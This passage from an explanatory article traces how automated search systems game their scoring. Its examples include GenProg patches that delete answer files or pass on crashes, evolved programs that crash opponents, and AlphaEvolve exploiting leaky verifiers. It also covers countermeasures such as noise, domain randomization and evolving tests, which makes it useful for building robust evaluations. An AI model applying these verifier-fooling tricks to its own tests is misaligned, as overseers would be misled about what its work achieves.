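Lehman and colleagues add that many perfect scores suddenly appeared because one candidate had deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave the other candidates full marks too. They don't explain how the test worked, but a common mistake would have this effect. If the evaluator counted the lines that a comparison program listed as different, a missing answer file would give a count of zero, the same as a perfect match, because the comparison program would print an error message instead of a list.

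When a program deletes the answer file, every program tested afterwards scores higher, including those with no code for deleting anything. A robot that falls over, by contrast, passes the exploit only to its offspring. Because the program that deleted the file has no advantage over its peers, selection might discard it while the evaluator stays broken. Restoring the answer file before every test would limit the damage to one program.

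Lehman and colleagues cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, for this story. The paper doesn't mention deleted files, but it does explain how a candidate program could delete them. The researchers mutated assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, without any safety checks, so a candidate could do almost anything on the machine that tested it. Some ignored the standard signals to stop. Schulte and colleagues ran the tests inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one, and set an eight-second time limit. They left out two of their benchmark programs because their tests didn't restrain badly behaved candidates well enough.

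A virtual machine protects the researchers' computer, but it doesn't protect the score if the answer file is inside it with the candidate.

Other candidates slept to get around the limit on processor time that GenProg used to catch infinite loops. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time however long it runs. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. Sleeping can earn a good score if the test is weak enough, for example if it passes any program that doesn't print a particular error message.

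Weimer also lists candidates that shut down the command shell that had started them, and others that used so much memory that Linux sometimes killed GenProg itself. Some sent the developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned them about spamming. At least some of these behaviors were side effects of running randomly edited code rather than exploits, since killing the program that scores it doesn't raise a candidate's score.

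Evolved candidates other than programs can also cause this kind of damage. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that only output the coordinates of its next move. According to Lehman and colleagues, it won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

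The network's output units used an exponential function, which made huge coordinates easy to reach. If a unit's input is *x* and the coordinate is *e^x*, raising *x* from 5 to 10 moves the coordinate from about 148 to about 22,000. A board 22,000 squares on each side takes up 484 megabytes at one byte per square, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would not have run out of memory, and the distant move would have been a wasted turn.

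### How many accepted patches were correct

GenProg's developers later tested it on 105 defects from eight open-source programs, with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests between them. SIGEVO's announcement of a prize for this work, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), reports that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 defects at an average cost of $7.32 per successful repair.

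In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT checked all 414 patches that GenProg had reported for the 55 defects. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the correct output for every input in the test suite. GenProg's patches had all passed the tests, so all should have been plausible, but only 110 were. The researchers judged 5 of those 110 to be correct, and these covered 2 of the 105 defects.

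All 304 implausible patches were for two programs, the image library libtiff and the programming language PHP. Most of libtiff's test scripts (73 of 78) checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. GenProg's developers had apparently inherited these scripts from libtiff's developers.

The fault in the PHP tests was subtler. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script with the patched copy of PHP, so a bad patch could break the script that was checking it. When a process ends, Unix reports a number whose upper eight bits hold the exit code (zero for success) and whose lower bits record any signal that killed the process. GenProg discarded the lower eight bits and accepted the patch if the rest was zero. It therefore rejected a patch when the script failed with exit code 1 (reported as 256, which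 becomes 1), but accepted one when an illegal memory access crashed the script (signal 11, reported as 11, which becomes 0).

Weimer had described this problem in his keynote two years earlier, where he summed up GenProg's solution as "always segfault" (always crash). He suggested checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. Those checks would have exposed most of the faults in this section.

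Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches were equivalent to deleting one statement or block of code, or to making the program return or exit early. Usually only one test used the faulty feature, so removing it made no other test fail. One patch for libtiff removed a faulty safety check and reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

The mutation rule helps explain why deletions were so common. Suppose a program has 1,000 statements, and 100 of them are equally likely places for a change. A mutation makes one particular deletion with probability 1/3 × 1/100, or one in 300. A particular insertion also requires picking the right one of the 1,000 statements to copy, so its probability is one in 300,000. If both changes pass the tests, GenProg will nearly always find the deletion first.

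Evolution wasn't essential to the problem. Qi and colleagues also examined RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries patches in a fixed order:

| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Equivalent to one deletion or early exit | Correct | Defects correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

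For comparison, the researchers also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It did at least as well as the more elaborate systems, finding plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3.

Counting defects is better than counting patches, because GenProg often produced many patches for the same defect from different random starts. The 105 defects also include 36 cases in which the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to fix. Even counting only the other 69, two correct repairs are about 3%. Qi and colleagues were promoting a rival approach, but they backed their verdict on each incorrect GenProg patch with a new test that anyone could run.

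The researchers added these tests to the suites, corrected the scoring scripts and reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced an incorrect patch. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all incorrect. After the researchers added a test for each of those two defects, GenProg found no patches.

Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer and Stephanie Forrest, write that better fitness functions or restrictions on the programs eventually led to improved programs in their GenProg stories. The reruns show that this doesn't always happen. Closing a loophole helps only if the search can reach a correct solution. Another repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could reach only 3 of those patches. The score also gave little guidance. For most defects the original program failed just one test, so a partial fix usually scored no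 better than the unchanged program.

Weimer defines the quality of a repair as the lower of the technique's quality and the test suite's quality. The original test suite limited GenProg's results, but with stronger tests the limiting factor was GenProg itself.

### Patches judged by a second set of tests

Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, co-wrote another critical study of it, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015). The study tested GenProg on programs students had written for six small assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers built the other mainly with a tool that generates tests to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

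GenProg used the instructor's tests to repair 778 faulty versions. The researchers gave it a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the suite, and ran each combination of faulty version and share of the suite 20 times, for 62,240 runs. About 26% of the runs produced a patch that passed every test GenProg was given. The researchers then ran these patches on the second suite, which GenProg had not used. The median patch passed 75% of those tests, and the mean was 68.7%.

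In machine learning, a solution *overfits* when it does well on the examples used to find it and worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues found that patches overfitted less when GenProg could use more of the instructor's tests. They overfitted much more when the two suites swapped roles and the generated tests guided the repair. For programs that already passed most of their tests, GenProg was more likely to break something in the second suite than to fix something.

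These percentages don't give the share of patches that were fully correct, so they aren't directly comparable with the counts from MIT. The second suite had only six to ten tests for each assignment, so the pass rates are coarse. The model solutions were 13 to 24 lines long, and results may differ for large programs.

The students overfitted too, and GenProg did no worse than they did. The students had worked under similar conditions, since their grades depended on how many tests their programs passed, and the grading system reported that number after each submission without revealing the tests. But the students had read the assignment, while GenProg had only the tests.

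### Test-based repair since then

Lo and Le Goues found that overfitting also occurs in repair systems that analyse a program's meaning and construct a patch from logical constraints, rather than making random edits. The constraints come from tests, so they omit any requirement the tests don't check.

GenProg's developers came to describe its behaviour in much the same way as their critics. When the 2009 paper received an award for its influence ten years later, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) titled their retrospective *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. Qi and colleagues received a similar award for their critique in June 2025.

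In April 2026, *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argued that overfitting is a built-in limit of repair without a full specification, and that researchers should learn to measure and explain it instead of expecting to eliminate it. If the tests omit a requirement, no algorithm can recover it from them. Even with a complete specification, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it meets that specification. It is still possible to prove that particular programs do. For example, given a complete specification of sorting, a computer can check a proof that one sorting program always satisfies it.

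Generating more tests automatically helps only partly. A tool can easily produce new inputs, but each test also needs a correct output. The tool can take that output from the original program to check that a patch hasn't broken anything that used to work, but this doesn't work for inputs that the original program got wrong.

An imperfect patch can still be useful to a person who reviews it. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (2024), Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun studied developers who debugged with suggestions from repair tools. Correct suggestions made them faster, and most viewed the tools favorably even though the quality of the patches varied. When tools are used this way, a developer reviews the patches that pass the tests and decides whether to use them. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model edits the programs, again rely on an automatic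 score to choose among thousands of candidates.

### A suspicious result that was correct

Babak Hodjat tested EC-Star, a system that spreads genetic programming over many computers, by having it evolve rules for a multiplexer, a circuit that uses some of its inputs to choose which of the others to pass on. EC-Star produced a solution that looked too short to be right. Lehman and colleagues recount that the experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, the rules were always correct.

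The explanation was the order in which the system's logic engine applied the rules. For example, if order doesn't matter, a multiplexer with two address bits and four data bits needs eight rules of the form "if these bits have these values, output 1" (or 0), one for each value of each data bit. If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, five are enough. Four of them give the cases where the output is 1, and a final rule outputs 0 for everything else. Someone who had forgotten about the order would think three rules were missing.

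If the experimenters had penalized the short solution as an exploit, they would have discarded a correct answer. They could confirm that it was correct because a multiplexer has few enough possible inputs to test them all. The small one has 64, and one with three address bits and eight data bits has 2,048. A sorting program has no limit on its possible inputs, so testing alone can't prove it correct. The short multiplexer solution also works only where the engine applies the rules in the same order, so anyone who moved it to a different engine would need to test it again.

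## Noise, physical trials and evolving tests as countermeasures

In most of these cases, researchers dealt with the exploit manually: they watched the winner, patched the evaluator and reran the search. Lehman and colleagues recommend that practitioners view their simulated solutions regularly and examine each experiment as an opponent would, looking for choices that seem harmless but that a candidate could exploit. Evolutionary roboticists need winners that work on real robots, so they also developed methods that keep some exploits from raising a candidate's fitness during the search.

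### Watching, patching and rerunning

Watching a simulation can reveal faults that slow evolution as well as faults that inflate scores. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to guide a simulated robot arm to a point in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. Lehman and colleagues recount that the pair watched the arm and found that the new version had disabled its main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

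A person can repair any of the four kinds of failure by hand. Someone who knows the goal can even correct a misstated score by adding what the formula left out, which the automatic methods below can't do.

The number of repairs varies a lot from case to case. Sims made one change to stop his creatures from falling to gain speed, while Ofria went through three versions of his test in Avida. The physicists working with the carbon model gave up after the second exploit.

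It is also hard to know when to stop looking for flaws. In the earlier example, an evaluator has fifty flaws, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being found per evaluation, and each run lasts 2,500 evaluations. If each run that finds an exploit leads to one repair, the experimenter needs about 36 runs to fix 22 of the flaws. Half of all runs will then find none of the remaining 28, so the evaluator may well look sound. A run of 100,000 evaluations would almost certainly find at least one.

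### Matching the noise of a real robot

Controllers evolved in simulation often perform worse on the physical robot, a loss known as the *reality gap*. Testing every candidate on the robot avoids the gap but takes far longer. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving, at 39 minutes per generation. Someone also has to keep a physical robot powered, return it to its starting position and repair it when it breaks.

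Many roboticists doubted that simulation could replace physical trials. Rodney Brooks had warned that programs which worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether adding the right amount of noise to the simulation, as random errors in sensor readings and wheel speeds, would help programs work on real robots.

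They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, and built a simulator from equations fitted to measurements of the real machine. In one task the robot had to drive around without hitting obstacles, and in the other it had to approach a lamp. For each task they made five runs with no noise, five with the noise they had measured on the robot, and five with twice that much, for 30 runs in all. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot. They gave each controller one mark out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and another for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The averages were:

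| Noise in simulator | Obstacles: behaviour | Obstacles: match | Lamp: behaviour | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave the marks themselves, and each average covers only five controllers, so small differences mean little. But the measured level of noise ranked first in all four columns and improved the match by more than one mark in each.

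Some controllers exploited the wrong noise level in simulation. Without noise, the simulated robot always reacted identically to the same situation. One controller made the robot turn exactly 90 degrees each time and circle the room indefinitely, which earned a high score. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it couldn't settle into this circuit. The controller's network did not account for one side of the robot, and the robot hit objects.

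Another controller exploited the doubled noise. Each of its two light sensors drove the wheel on the opposite side, but when the robot faced the lamp, so little light reached the sensors that their readings were too weak to switch on both wheels at once. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings enough to drive the robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The controller scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how well the real robot's behaviour matched it.

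*Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes an earlier finding by Grefenstette and colleagues that too much simulated noise is better than too little, because it encourages more general solutions. The Khepera marks are inconclusive on this point, since doubled noise gave a slightly better match than no noise in one task and a slightly worse one in the other. The jittering robot shows that adding noise doesn't always prevent exploits, because a controller can come to depend on the noise as it can on any other feature of the simulation.

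### Varying whatever the robot shouldn't rely on

Jakobi later explained the jittering robot by noting that the extra noise was present in every trial. A controller that needed the noise could therefore score well every time. If the noise level had varied between trials, the same controller would have failed in the quieter ones.

His *envelope-of-noise* method builds on this. The programmer starts by listing the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, which Jakobi calls the base set. A simulator also contains many details that the programmer had to fill in somehow and that may have no counterpart in reality. The method treats the two differently:

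- Details outside the base set vary so much from trial to trial that no controller can score well every time by using them.
- Interactions in the base set vary a little from trial to trial, so that a controller has to tolerate the simulator's inaccuracies.

Jakobi first tried this on a memory task. A Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn to the same side at a T-junction. The simulator had no T-junction. When the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. In the real maze, the opening of the first corridor would be behind the robot, but in the simulator there was a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensors' response to that part of the wall unreliable, so that they gave maximum readings in some trials and low or random ones in others. He also varied the width of the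 corridors between 13 and 23 centimetres, along with their length, the robot's starting angle and the way it steered.

Evolution in simulation took about four hours, and the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then tested one evolved controller on a real Khepera. It turned the right way in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

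The second task was harder to simulate. A camera-guided robot hanging from a gantry had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square while overhead lamps flashed at different frequencies. Researchers had earlier evolved controllers for this task on the gantry itself in about 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

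Jakobi based his simulator on observed brightness ranges rather than a model of the lamps. A pixel showing a wall nearly always had a brightness between 0 and 13, and one showing a white shape had 14 or 15. The simulator kept to these ranges, but within them the brightness flickered over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in others. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could have any value, so they were useless to a controller. On the real gantry, under the flashing lamps, one evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials.

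Since Jakobi tested only one controller for each task, his 255 successes in 260 trials show how reliable those two controllers were, not how often the method produces a reliable one. Some of the improvement over the earlier gantry controllers may also come from a change in design. Jakobi first tried the older kind of neural network and evolutionary algorithm in his simulator, but switched to a different design after repeated runs produced nothing reliable. Those failed runs also show the method's main drawback, which is that too much variation can prevent evolution from producing a working controller.

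### A worked example with random time steps

The contact fault that gave Cheney's soft robots free energy at long time steps shows how variation can remove an exploit's advantage.

Suppose that an ordinary crawler covers 100 centimetres whatever the time step, while a vibrating robot moves only because of the fault. The vibrating robot's distance is proportional to the free energy it gets, which grows with the square of the time step *dt*. At a fixed step of 0.01 seconds, it covers 150 centimetres and beats the crawler.

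Now let the simulator draw a new time step for each trial, with every value between *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.01 seconds equally likely. The average of *dt*² is

*(b³ − a³) / (3(b − a)) = 0.000037*

At the fixed step, *dt*² was 0.0001, so the vibrating robot now travels only 37% of its former distance on average. That is about 56 centimetres, which is less than the crawler travels.

Averaging isn't always enough. If the fault added twice as much distance, the vibrating robot would average 111 centimetres and win again. Scoring each robot by the worst of ten trials would stop it, because at least one of the ten usually has a short time step. The vibrating robot's expected score would then be about 12 centimetres. Worst-case scoring also removes most of the reward that averaging leaves for a crawler that uses the fault to gain a little extra distance.

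Random time steps take about 2.6 times as much computing as a fixed step of 0.01 seconds. A fixed step of 0.001 seconds would shrink the fault more but take ten times as much computing as the 0.01-second step.

Variation can counter simulator faults, as in this example, and also measurement artifacts that depend on a condition the experimenter can change. This is why randomizing the order of food and poison worked, and Thompson's plan to score each circuit on about ten chips would have applied the same principle to hardware. But the experimenter has to think of each feature to vary, and Jakobi warns that the arbitrary parts of a simulator can be "subtle and hard to spot". Variation also doesn't stop a program from overwriting its own score or correct a fitness function that rewards the wrong behavior. Sims's towers, for example, would still fall over if the time step varied.

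Reinforcement learning researchers use a similar method called *domain randomization*. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, weight, motor strength, sensor delay or object colour. The agent has to earn its reward across all these variations, and researchers hope that the real world falls within their range. OpenAI's robot hand, which learned in simulation to turn a block in its fingers, is a well-known example from 2018.

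An agent with memory can work out during an episode how slippery or heavy things are and adjust its behaviour, which is useful on a real robot. In principle, it could also learn to recognize the episodes in which exploiting a fault raises its score, and exploit it only in those. Scoring the agent on its worst episode would remove the reward for doing so if the fault is absent in some episodes, but averaging its scores across episodes wouldn't.

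### Using data from the real robot

Another approach is to make the simulator more accurate. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm to tune the settings of two common physics simulators. Settings scored well if the simulated robot reproduced movements that motion capture had recorded from a real one. The tuned simulators did better than ones with generic settings.

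However, the recordings can only correct a simulator for the kinds of movement they contain, and a search for high scores may well produce other kinds. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) adds that even the best simulators can't be infinitely exact, and that some, such as fluid simulators, can run slower than reality.

Keeping the robot simple isn't a dependable safeguard either. In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity for morphology-in-the-loop flapping wing design* (2019), researchers evolved wing designs in simulation, built some of them and measured how far their real performance differed from the simulation. The gap didn't rise steadily with complexity, so an engineer who builds only the simplest designs can't assume that the gap for the others follows the same trend.

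Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux accepted that the simulator would be wrong in places and tried to learn where. Their *transferability approach* assumes that some simulated behaviours carry over to the robot better than others, and that similar behaviours carry over about equally well. If so, a few physical trials can help estimate how well thousands of untested candidates would carry over.

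The search proceeds mostly in simulation. From time to time, the researchers run one of its candidates on the real robot and measure the disparity between the two behaviours:

*D(c) = |distance in simulation − distance in reality|*

Distance is a simple choice for a walking robot, but the formula could compare whole paths instead. A regression model then learns to predict *D* from features of the simulated behaviour, and each candidate's predicted *D* serves as its second score.

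For example, suppose a gait with its feet on the ground 90% of the time has a disparity of 10 centimetres, and one with its feet on the ground 20% of the time has a disparity of 110 centimetres. A straight line through these two results predicts a disparity of about 96 centimetres for an untested gait with its feet on the ground 30% of the time. With more trials and more features, the prediction can follow a more complicated pattern.

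The algorithm doesn't add the two scores together. It keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Suppose the population contains these three gaits:

| Gait | Distance in simulation | Predicted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 cm | 120 cm |
| B | 100 cm | 15 cm |
| C | 80 cm | 20 cm |

Gait B goes farther than C and has a smaller predicted disparity, so it eliminates C. A and B both survive. A would win an ordinary search, but an engineer who wants to use a real robot would choose B.

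Koos and his colleagues tried the approach on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged robot with eight motors that had to walk. In both cases about ten physical trials were enough to find controllers that worked well on the real robot. In the walking-robot example, with its 20,000 simulated trials, that would be one physical trial for every 2,000 simulated ones.

With so few trials, the regression will mispredict the disparity of some behaviours, and selection will favour candidates whose disparity it underestimates, so the optimizer's curse also affects the second score. The engineer should therefore test the chosen controller on the robot before relying on it, and add the result to the regression if the prediction was poor.

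Physical trials are good at exposing simulator faults, including ones nobody has thought of, because the experimenter doesn't need to know why a behaviour fails to transfer. They can also expose a controller that tampers with the simulator's record of its score, provided that somebody measures the real robot independently. They are weaker against measurement artifacts, because the camera or tape measure used in the trial can also give false readings. They do not detect a misstated score. Sims's towers would fall in reality too, so the disparity between simulation and reality would be close to zero and the algorithm would treat them as excellent results.

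### Tests that evolve with the solutions

The methods so far change the environment in which candidates run. Hillis (1990) instead let the tests evolve, in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*.

He was looking for short *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The best known network for 16 numbers had 65 steps in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

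A sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will correctly sort any sequence, so a complete check of a 16-input network takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tests. Checking Hillis's population of 65,536 networks completely would have taken about 4.3 billion tests per generation, so he estimated each network's quality from a random sample of tests.

The best network from these runs had 65 steps. Hillis found that the population got stuck on a few decent solutions that could improve only by first getting worse. He also found that after a few generations, most tests were so easy that nearly every network passed them.

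He therefore added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 tests and shared a grid location with one network. The network's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, and the parasite's score was the number the network failed. Both populations then reproduced with mutation and recombination.

Suppose a network sorts all but 60 of the 65,536 sequences. Fifteen random tests have only a 1.4% chance of including one of the 60, so the network usually looks perfect. When the tests evolve, a parasite that contains one of those sequences outscores its neighbours and leaves more offspring, so the tests that expose the fault become more common as the faulty network spreads.

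With parasites, Hillis's best network had 61 steps, one more than the best known. He writes that these runs gave consistently better and faster results, but he doesn't report how many he made or how much they varied. Most of the best known networks began with the same 32 steps, so he started the whole population with those, and evolution had to find only the rest. He did this in runs with and without parasites, so it doesn't explain the improvement from 65 steps to 61, but it does make the 61-step result less impressive.

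One well-known way evolving tests can fail is *cycling*, in which the populations of networks and tests keep returning to earlier states and the networks don't get better. Suppose one type of network fails test A and another fails test B. While the first type is common, A spreads, so the second type takes over. Then B spreads, A dies out because it no longer catches anything, and the first type can return. A common remedy is to keep an archive of old tests and continue to use some of them, which makes each evaluation longer.

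In *disengagement*, one population gets so far ahead of the other that the scores no longer separate better individuals from worse ones. If every network fails every test, or passes every test, all the networks have the same score. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* examines how progress suffers when the problem favours one side. Sorting probably favours the tests at first, since it is much easier to find a sequence that defeats a poor network than to build a good network. Rewarding tests that defeat many networks but not all of them can reduce the problem, because a test that defeats every network doesn't help to choose between them.

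Evolving tests are suited to measurement artifacts that come from a narrow or predictable choice of inputs, but they don't stop a candidate from deleting the answer file. They could also have helped with GenProg's web server, whose original tests included no ordinary POST request, as long as the test generator could produce one and had the correct response to compare against.

Evolving tests also can't correct the rule that judges an answer. Hillis's networks could only swap numbers, so their output always contained exactly the numbers they had received. The sorting program that GenProg repaired had no such restriction. It returned an empty list, which passed the order check whatever the input, so no number of generations of evolving tests could have produced one that the program failed.

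## Search driven by language models: how it works and what it has exploited

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, evolve programs as GenProg did, but they use a large language model as the *variation operator*, the step that turns old candidates into new ones. The model reads some of the better programs so far and writes another. This method is called *LLM-driven evolutionary search*.

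The method has found new mathematics. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that any one of these results might have taken an expert a few months, but his team took a day or two, despite not being experts in many of the fields. The same experiments exposed faults in the scoring code.

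### One round of the loop

FunSearch's best-known task was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of grid points with no three on a line. The grid has three positions in each direction, and lines wrap around its edges. In two dimensions, the largest set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, too many to try every set.

FunSearch doesn't evolve the set directly. It evolves a short Python function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. One round of the search goes like this:

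1. The system picks a few high-scoring functions from a stored population.
2. It puts them into a prompt, ordered by score, and asks the language model for a better version.
3. The model writes a new function.
4. The evaluator runs the function, builds the set and counts its points. A function that crashes or takes too long gets no score.
5. The new function joins the population with its score and may appear in later prompts.

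If FunSearch kept only the top scorers, near-copies of one function would soon fill the population, so it splits the population into groups that evolve separately. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into bins by their features and keeps the best one in each. It produced the collection of gaits that included the elbow-walking robot.

People can read the candidates because they are short programs. According to Dharna and colleagues, the FunSearch team noticed that one high-scoring function for a variant of the problem gave the same priority to any two points that differed only by a certain rotation of their coordinates. The researchers restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which led to the largest improvement in the cap set lower bound in 20 years.

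AlphaEvolve uses the same loop on longer programs. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as a combination of evolutionary computation and code generation. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call *search mode*, in which each candidate is itself a search program. Each candidate has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and it receives the score of the best construction it finds.

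### What changes from genetic programming

The main differences between the three systems are:

| | GenProg | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation operator | random edits | small language model | the strongest models available, sometimes mixed with cheaper ones |
| Code it changes | single statements | one function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| What the operator can read | nothing | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, problem description, hints, feedback |

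AlphaEvolve also uses relatively few programs. In one run described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), it generated and scored about 2,500. Longer runs can produce tens of thousands. FunSearch, by contrast, used millions of samples from its model, more than the million or so robots in each of Cheney's soft-robot experiments.

Even a small number of programs can have many chances to hit a flaw, because in search mode a single program can try millions of constructions within its time limit. Suppose that one construction in 100,000 exploits a fault in the scoring rule, and that the program ranks constructions by the same rule. If it tries a million constructions at random, it has a 99.995% chance of finding the fault.

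A language model's edits are also larger than those of random mutation, and purposeful. A single edit can define a new data type or call the operating system, whereas GenProg could only reuse statements already in the program. This makes it easier to reach all-or-nothing exploits, which random mutation rarely finds because half-finished versions don't improve the fitness score.

The model's suggestions depend on the text it is given. Late in the 2,500-program run, the best programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues attributed this to an instruction in the prompt to suggest crazy ideas. If the scoring code is in the same file as the evolving code, or someone pastes it into the prompt, the model can use that too, so an exploit no longer has to arise by chance.

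However, the problem description affects only what the model writes, and the score alone determines which programs are kept. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Their prompt asked for a method that worked for a grid of any size, but they scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those sizes. For other sizes, a program from this experiment found the best tiling only sometimes. It had overfitted, like the GenProg patches that failed a second set of tests.

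### Mathematical checks with gaps

Many mathematical conditions apply to infinitely many points, and a computer can check only some of those points. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" verifiers that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points. They don't describe the functions it found, but a constructed example shows how such an exploit can work.

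Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with the lowest possible average, subject to the rule that it must never be negative. The best honest answer is zero everywhere. The verifier checks the rule at the points *k/N*, where *k* runs from 0 to *N*. Now consider

*f(x) = −sin²(πNx)*

At *x = k/N* this is −sin²(π*k*), which is zero, so the function passes at every point checked. Everywhere else it is negative, and its average is −1/2. If it is multiplied by 1,000, it still passes, and its average falls to −500. On a real computer, rounding errors would leave some of the checked values slightly below zero, so the function would pass only if the verifier tolerated very small errors, as many do.

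Doubling the number of check points exposes this function, because half of the points in the new grid fall where the function is lowest. But replacing *N* with 2*N* in the formula gives a function that passes the new checks too. Cheney's soft robots exploited a similar gap, but in time, by sinking into the floor between the simulator's contact checks.

A verifier for the moving sofa problem can have the same kind of gap. The problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. The answer is a curved shape with an area of about 2.22. Suppose a program describes the move as a list of positions, and the verifier checks only that the sofa fits inside the corridor at each one. A rectangle one unit wide and 50 long fits in the corridor before the corner and, turned 90 degrees, after it. A list of these two positions would pass with an area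 of 50, although the rectangle could never get round the corner.

Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, calls this kind of fault "clipping" in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), using the video-game term for objects passing through walls. Tao and his co-authors guarded against clipping by counting only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents used a similar fault to push ramps out of their playground.

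A verifier's numerical tolerance is another weak point. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Because computers store most distances only approximately, the first verifier treated distances as equal if they differed by only a very small amount.

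If that error is an absolute number, such as 10⁻⁹, shrinking the polygon is enough to pass. For example, if a vertex's distances to four others are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the largest and smallest differ by 0.6. Shrinking the polygon by a factor of a billion reduces that difference to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the verifier treats the distances as equal. But the polygon still has the same shape, so its distances are as unequal in proportion as before.

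Tao reports that AlphaEvolve instead placed many of the points in almost the same spot, so that the verifier couldn't tell their distances apart. This can work even if the polygon has to be one unit wide. For example, four points can sit very close together at one end of a line of length 1 and four at the other end, in a slight curve so that the polygon stays convex. Each point is then almost exactly 1 away from four others. The version of the score that Georgiev and colleagues published also penalizes very short sides. The carbon search found a similarly degenerate arrangement when it piled its atoms onto one point.

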